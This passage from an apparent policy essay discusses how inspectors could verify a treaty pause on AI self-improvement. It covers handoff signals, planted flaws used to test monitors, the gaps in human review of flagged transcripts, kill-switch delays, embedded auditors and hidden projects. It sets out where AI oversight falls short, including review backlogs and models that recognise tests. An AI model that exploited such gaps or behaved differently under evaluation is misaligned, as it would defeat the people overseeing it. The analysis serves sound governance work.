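*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why a breach of the pause could be hard to see. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper focuses on software improvements because a company can put a better model to work on AI research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to build. An inspector who only counted chips could not tell whether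 a company was using them to serve customers or to run models that were building their successors.

Inspections would also have to be frequent. Chan and colleagues calculate from historical estimates that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. An inspector who visited every three months could then miss as much progress as today's pace would produce in about two and a half years.

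The Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests what outsiders could look for inside a company. It uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to agents, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. An inspector could look for this without first measuring how capable the agents are.

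The table compares signals of this kind with others that do require measuring capability.

| Signal | What the inspector examines | Capability test? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Computing power that agents can use for experiments without a person's approval | No | The company labels the jobs |
| Access logs | Which models worked on which training runs | No | Logs cover only known machines |
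| Approvals | Who authorised training runs and internal use | No | People can sign without understanding |
| Share of work | How much of the code or research agents produce | Not for simple counts | Already close to the maximum |
| Planted flaws | How many deliberate faults get past monitors and reviewers | No, this tests the oversight | Real faults may be subtler |
| Pace of progress | Benchmark scores or training efficiency | Yes | People may have caused the gains |
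| Research skill | How well a model does AI research | Yes | A model may recognise the test |

An inspector can easily count the share of work done by AI, but can learn little from it about control. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. If people write 10 of every 100 lines of code and agents then double their output, the human share falls to about 5 percent, even though people write as much as before.

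Measures of authority are more useful. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and report any case where an agent made one. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* supports worldwide laws to keep people in control of AI development, though its writer is a critic of broad rules on RSI.

Inspectors could test whether approvers catch flawed proposals by submitting some and counting the rejections. US regulators already use similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray feeds that its screeners watch, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

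Human review at AI companies looks limited by this standard. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Automated filters choose which transcripts people read, so the most serious may well be among them. But if one incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them all at 50 a week would take almost two years. Staff could probably work faster in an emergency, though Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough in a severe case.

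Inspectors would also need to test how quickly people use a kill switch. In OpenAI's September incident, staff took two and a half hours to stop the run after a person began reviewing the alert. Inspectors could measure such a delay without knowing anything about the model's abilities, but to decide how long a delay is acceptable, they would have to estimate how much damage the model could do in the meantime.

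### The gap in measurement

Records of work and approvals can show whether people still direct research, but not how fast a training loop is improving itself. A treaty that limited this rate would need a reliable way to show that a loop had stayed below the limit. Chen and colleagues found that "governance-grade measurement of self-improvement" was the least developed niche in the research they surveyed.

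Their classification sorts improvement loops by whether a person reviews each change, people audit the results of an automatic test, or nobody reviews anything. An inspector could check a loop's class from records. A treaty would need more than that, because two loops in the same class can improve at very different rates. A system that gets 1 percent better each month is 13 percent better after a year, while one that gets 20 percent better each month is almost nine times as good. To tell these two systems apart, the inspector has to measure what they can do.

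*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes a similar lack of information. It says that frontier laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's own ideas. Companies could report the first two from their records, but the third is much harder because it requires judging which ideas made a model better.

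Sarma and colleagues also introduce a taxonomy of activities relevant to RSI, and propose policies meant to work across a range of possible paths for AI development. A shared taxonomy would help negotiators decide which activities a pause covers. They say that no system disclosed by companies sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. If so, a pause on RSI in the strict sense would not stop any work that companies have disclosed. A pause should therefore be easier to accept now than after companies depend on such systems.

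CSET's *When AI Builds AI* distinguishes measures of capability from signs of automation inside companies. The report says that evidence of automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that early transparency laws don't focus on automation. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It has an initial grant of $875,000 to work on this, far less than companies spend on automating research.

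### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's, could see some of what companies don't publish. In September, Amodei made them the first of his steps for pacing AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring private auditors or public bodies to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or embedding auditors or officials in companies to audit or supervise research. They compare this with how, in the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks.

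Khanna's planned bill would put auditors inside American companies. In September he also wrote to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask whether they would accept inspections by a nongovernmental agency if the United States and China signed a treaty. None responded to requests for comment, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), and Khanna doubted that they would answer in full.

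The voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic show what evaluators can do and where their access ends. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in records of real agent activity. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. METR's study of Anthropic contained redactions, and a planned check of how much compute went to safety work was dropped midway. A treaty would probably depend on checks of this kind.

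Pistillo and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary access will be enough in the long run. Apollo is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, so it knows these limits well, but it could also gain work if audits became mandatory.

A treaty would also require each country to have inspectors at the other's companies, or a third party that both trusted, because an evaluator trusted by the US government may not reassure the Chinese government. Those inspectors might need less access than an employee has, since they could check job records, approvals and responses to planted flaws without learning how a company trains its models. Rivals would therefore probably find it easiest to share the signals that don't require a capability test.

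### Secrecy, capture and hidden projects

Even job records, which list experiments and the compute each one used, would help a rival work out which ideas a company thought were promising. Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify an agreement. For example, a device might add up the compute that agents used and report only the total. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a consortium to speed up this work, co-led by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such devices would need strong protection. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents already have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and an inspection tool connected to the same systems would give attackers another target.

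Inspection powers could also be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow down every company except one it favoured. Foreign inspectors would partly guard against this, since Chinese officials, for example, have no reason to protect a company the American government favours. But they might exaggerate breaches to slow the whole American industry. Using inspectors from several countries and publishing their methods would reduce both dangers, though it would give more people access to sensitive information.

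Hidden projects are a harder problem, because they don't have to be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI can do expert research at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. One percent of that compute would still support more than 10,000, while leading companies now employ thousands. But a hidden project would have only one percent of the compute for experiments, and the evidence is mixed on whether running fewer experiments would hold it back. If ideas tested on small models work on large ones, a small project could get far before anyone noticed.

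Inspectors at the largest laboratories would also miss newer companies. Conitzer names four start-ups that work on RSI or closely related ideas, including one called Recursive. If a treaty covered only established developers, work could move to companies like these.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubts that Beijing would comply with a treaty at all. Whether inspections could overcome that doubt depends on how good they are. Suppose one state thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other has a secret project. Inspectors who would find such a project 80 percent of the time look and find nothing. If they never raise false alarms, the remaining chance of a secret project is

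(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 23%

In the stag hunt with r = 3/2, this chance is below the one-third limit, so the state should hold back. If the inspectors would find only half of such projects, the chance falls to 43 percent, which is still above the limit, so the state should start its own project. But if both states believed r was 10, the limit would be 90 percent, and they should hold back even without an inspection.
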